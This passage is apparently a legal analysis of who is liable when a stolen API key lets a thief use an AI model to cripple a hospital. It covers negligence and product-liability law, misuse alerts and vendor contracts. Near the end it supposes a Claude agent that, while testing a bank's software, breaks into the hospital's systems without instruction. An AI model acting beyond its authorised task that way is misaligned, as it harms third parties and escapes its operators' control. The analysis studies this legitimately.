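Two older cases help an outsider who can show that a company ignored a warning. In 2013, thieves stole tens of millions of shoppers' card details from the retailer Target. The banks that had issued the cards sued, alleging that Target had turned off a security feature and ignored warnings as the attack began. In 2014, a federal judge in Minnesota let their negligence claim proceed, even though criminals had committed the theft and the banks' losses were financial. Target later settled with the banks for about $39 million.

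The other case is *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012). Thieves used the login details of Patco, a builder, to withdraw about $589,000 from its account over several days. The bank's software had scored each withdrawal as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank acted on the scores. A federal appeals court held that the bank's security was not commercially reasonable. The bank's failure to act is similar to leaving a misuse alert unread, but Patco was the bank's own customer and relied on a payments statute that a hospital with no connection to the bank couldn't use.

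Causation is often the hardest part to prove. In 2020 a patient died after a ransomware attack forced a hospital in Düsseldorf to send her ambulance to another city. German prosecutors investigated the attackers for negligent homicide but couldn't establish that the delay had caused her death.

### Product liability and consumer law

Product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness in the same way. A manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the injury. US courts have disagreed for years about whether software is a product or a service.

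The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Models released earlier that autumn, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, stay under the 1985 rules unless their vendors substantially modify them.

Several of the directive's rules would help an injured patient. A vendor can't limit its liability to the patient by contract or reduce it because a criminal also contributed to the harm. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence and can presume the product was defective if the vendor refuses. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital couldn't recover anything, and no one can claim for damage to equipment used only for professional purposes.

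The patient would still have to show that the model lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. The vendor would reply that the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested, so nobody can expect perfect safeguards. The vendor might also argue that the model only supplied information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. That argument is fairly strong if the model explained how an attack works, but weak if it ran the attack itself.

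Customer-held records create a further difficulty, because a defendant has to disclose only the evidence it has. If the bank holds the prompts, the patient needs another legal route to get them, preferably before they expire after 30 days. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

Consumer law is the least promising route. It mostly protects buyers, and the patient bought nothing from the vendor. Anthropic's business terms exclude consumer use. The FTC can act against exaggerated claims about safeguards, but that doesn't usually compensate people injured in an attack.

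### Why the chatbot cases are a poor guide

The best-known AI injury cases concern consumer chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the main claims proceed and treated the company's app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let the mother pursue Google as an alleged component maker. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, brought similar claims against OpenAI in California.

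In both cases, the person who died had used the product himself. The company had designed the whole experience for the public and offered it directly to the user. The situation differs on all these points when a thief attacks a hospital through a bank's account. The hospital never used the model, a criminal chose to cause the harm, and the bank controlled the key.

The evidence also differs. Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone, but the hospital would have none of the thief's prompts. Under EFS or PSP, the vendor's staff wouldn't have them either.

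The judge's willingness to examine design choices is the part of *Garcia* most likely to carry over. A hospital could argue that a vendor designed its alerts badly, for example by sending them to a folder that nobody had to open. The claim against Google also suggests that a vendor can't always escape liability by showing that another company built the final product.

### A stolen key and a hospital

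Suppose a bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic, uses EFS with all three options on, and keeps its records in Amazon storage. A developer leaves an API key in a shared file, and a thief finds it.

- On day 1, the thief starts using the key to attack a hospital, dividing the work into ordinary-looking requests.
- On day 9, Anthropic's software recognises the pattern and sends the bank an alert.
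- On day 12, the thief shuts down the hospital's systems. A patient's surgery is delayed, and the patient suffers permanent injury.
- On day 14, a bank analyst opens the alert and revokes the key.

| | What it knew before day 12 | What it could have done | What it may owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Nothing, but it had the alert and the records | Revoked the key on day 9 | Damages to the patient and perhaps the hospital |
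| Anthropic | Probably the account and the type of harm | Phoned the bank or suspended its access | Probably little, unless a court finds it had a duty to follow up |
| Amazon | That encrypted files were arriving in storage | Almost nothing | Probably nothing |
| Bank's regulator | Nothing | Nothing about this attack | Nothing to the hospital or patient |

The thief owes the most but probably cannot be made to pay, so the bank is the obvious defendant. It lost the key, and it left a warning unread for five days even though it had chosen a service that sends warnings to the bank's own staff. If its fraud team answers payment alerts within minutes, a jury would want to know why nobody looked at this one.

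The bank still has serious defences. It could argue that it owed the hospital no duty, or that most such alerts are false. Its best defence may be that revoking the key on day 9 would have changed nothing. If the thief already had the hospital's administrator passwords by then, he could have finished the attack by hand or with a downloaded model. The bank's records could help settle this if it preserves them before they expire.

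A defendant with a small share of the fault can still owe a large sum. Suppose a California jury puts 60% of the fault on the thief, 25% on the hospital for poor security and 15% on the bank. The patient has $2 million in medical costs and lost earnings, and the jury awards another $1 million for pain. Under California's rules, the patient could collect the full $2 million from the bank, which could then ask the hospital to contribute. The bank would owe only its 15% share of the award for pain, or $150,000.

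Under the contract with Anthropic, the bank must promptly report a compromise if it "believes" one has happened, so it had no duty to report while the alert sat unread. OpenAI's clause similarly depends on what the customer knows. Negligence law is stricter because liability can also depend on what a reasonable bank would have found out.

Anthropic's liability to the hospital depends on whether it took on a duty to outsiders. US courts sometimes hold a company liable to third parties when it takes on a protective service and performs it carelessly. The hospital could argue that misuse detection is such a service, since it exists to protect people other than the bank. Anthropic would answer that it detected the attack and told the agreed recipient. That defense is good for day 9 but weaker for day 11 if Anthropic could see from its systems that nobody had opened a severe alert.

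If the bank had bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon would have run the detection and Anthropic would have known less. In its April 2026 documentation, AWS said it sends questions about suspected misuse to the email address on the customer's account. At many companies that address belongs to whoever first opened the account, so a bank should make sure somebody still reads it.

The regulator is nearly immune from liability. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the US Supreme Court rejected a shareholder's claim that federal supervisors had carelessly overseen a savings bank, because the law protects officials' policy judgments. UK financial regulators have similar immunity unless they act in bad faith. The bank's regulator could still examine how the bank handles alerts, and the bank would probably have to report the incident.

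### Changing one fact

First, if the software never raised an alert, the case against the bank depends mostly on the leaked key and on whether the bank's other security tools showed anything odd. The patient could argue that Anthropic's detector was inadequate, but would find this hard to prove without published catch rates showing what a reasonable detector finds. The bank would also struggle to bring a claim against Anthropic, which provides its services "as is". OpenAI does promise that its services will materially match their documentation, so a PSP customer should get any detection target written into that documentation or the contract.

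Now suppose Anthropic also saw the alert in full. The bank uses ordinary 30-day retention, and on day 9 an Anthropic reviewer reads the conversation, sees the hospital's name and only emails the bank. Anthropic's legal position is then much worse, because it knew who was in danger and could have suspended the key itself. Its terms free it from liability for suspensions, so it would have risked little from the bank by doing so.

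Even then, US law doesn't clearly make Anthropic liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to remove the group's supporters from their platforms. But the companies had no specific knowledge of that attack. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient is dangerous to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. That duty came from the relationship between therapist and patient, and a vendor's relationship with an anonymous thief is much weaker. Still, a jury would be more likely to sympathize with the plaintiff if a reviewer had read the hospital's name.

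PSP falls between these two versions. The alert was severe enough that OpenAI could phone the bank or restrict the key, but it couldn't warn a victim it couldn't identify.

Finally, suppose there was no thief. The bank asks a Claude agent to test its payments software, and the agent exploits a flaw and, without being told to, breaks into the hospital's systems. The bank is still responsible under the contracts. Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools and connected systems. OpenAI does the same for its agentic features and also requires users to provide suitable oversight.

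But an outsider's claim against the vendor is strongest here. The model did something that neither the bank nor a criminal asked for, which looks much more like a product defect than a stolen key does. Under a California law in force since January 2026, neither company can defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and each company's share of the fault. If the bank had given the agent broad network access and no supervision, it would probably bear a large share.

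### Should responsibility follow the power to prevent harm?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. US judges use a related test for negligence, from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A company is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the potential harm multiplied by its probability.

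In an invented example, a large bank and a county hospital each face a 1 in 500 chance each year that an alert left unread for days will lead to $20 million of avoidable damage. The expected harm is $40,000 a year. The bank could add misuse alerts to its existing night shift for $30,000 a year, so it should pay for the night cover. The hospital would have to hire a night team for $600,000 a year, fifteen times the expected harm. A cheaper precaution for the hospital may be a phone call from the vendor, or a security company that watches alerts for many hospitals.

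By this reasoning, the customer should be responsible for lost keys and unread alerts, and the vendor for how well its detector works. The standard contracts instead hold the customer responsible for all activity under the account, including attacks that only a better detector could have caught.

Customer-held data could make this worse. The vendor still decides what its software looks for, how suspicious a pattern must be before it is reported, and when to change either. The customer can't inspect these choices. But because the customer holds the conversations, the vendor lacks much of the knowledge that might make it liable. When an attack gets through, the vendor can say that it never saw the conversations and that the customer had them all along.

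This objection is right about the incentive but overstates how much ignorance protects vendors. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court ruled that a company that strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids learning it counts as knowing it. A vendor could probably escape that rule by pointing out that its customers asked it not to read their text, often for good legal reasons. Negligence is harder to escape, because a court can ask whether a reasonable vendor would have designed the system differently. The privacy design also doesn't keep vendors completely ignorant, since OpenAI, at least, still learns how severe each alert is.

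Vendors should be held liable for failing to do what they can do without reading any text. Liability for everything they could have known would lead them to demand the records back, while limiting it to what they actually knew would reward them for knowing less. A vendor can measure its detector on planted attacks and publish the results. It can also record whether the customer has opened a severe alert, phone if nobody has done so within 24 hours, and then suspend the key. In the hospital case, this follow-up would have stopped the thief's use of Claude on about day 10, two days before the shutdown.

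Customers can negotiate such a rule into their contracts without waiting for courts or legislatures to adopt it. A bank can ask the vendor to commit to the phone call, exclude harm caused by thieves or the vendor's own carelessness from the indemnity, and raise the liability cap for failures of detection. It should also check its insurance, because since January 2026 US insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI claims from general liability policies. A small hospital has little power to negotiate these terms alone, but it could buy through a hospital group with more bargaining power.
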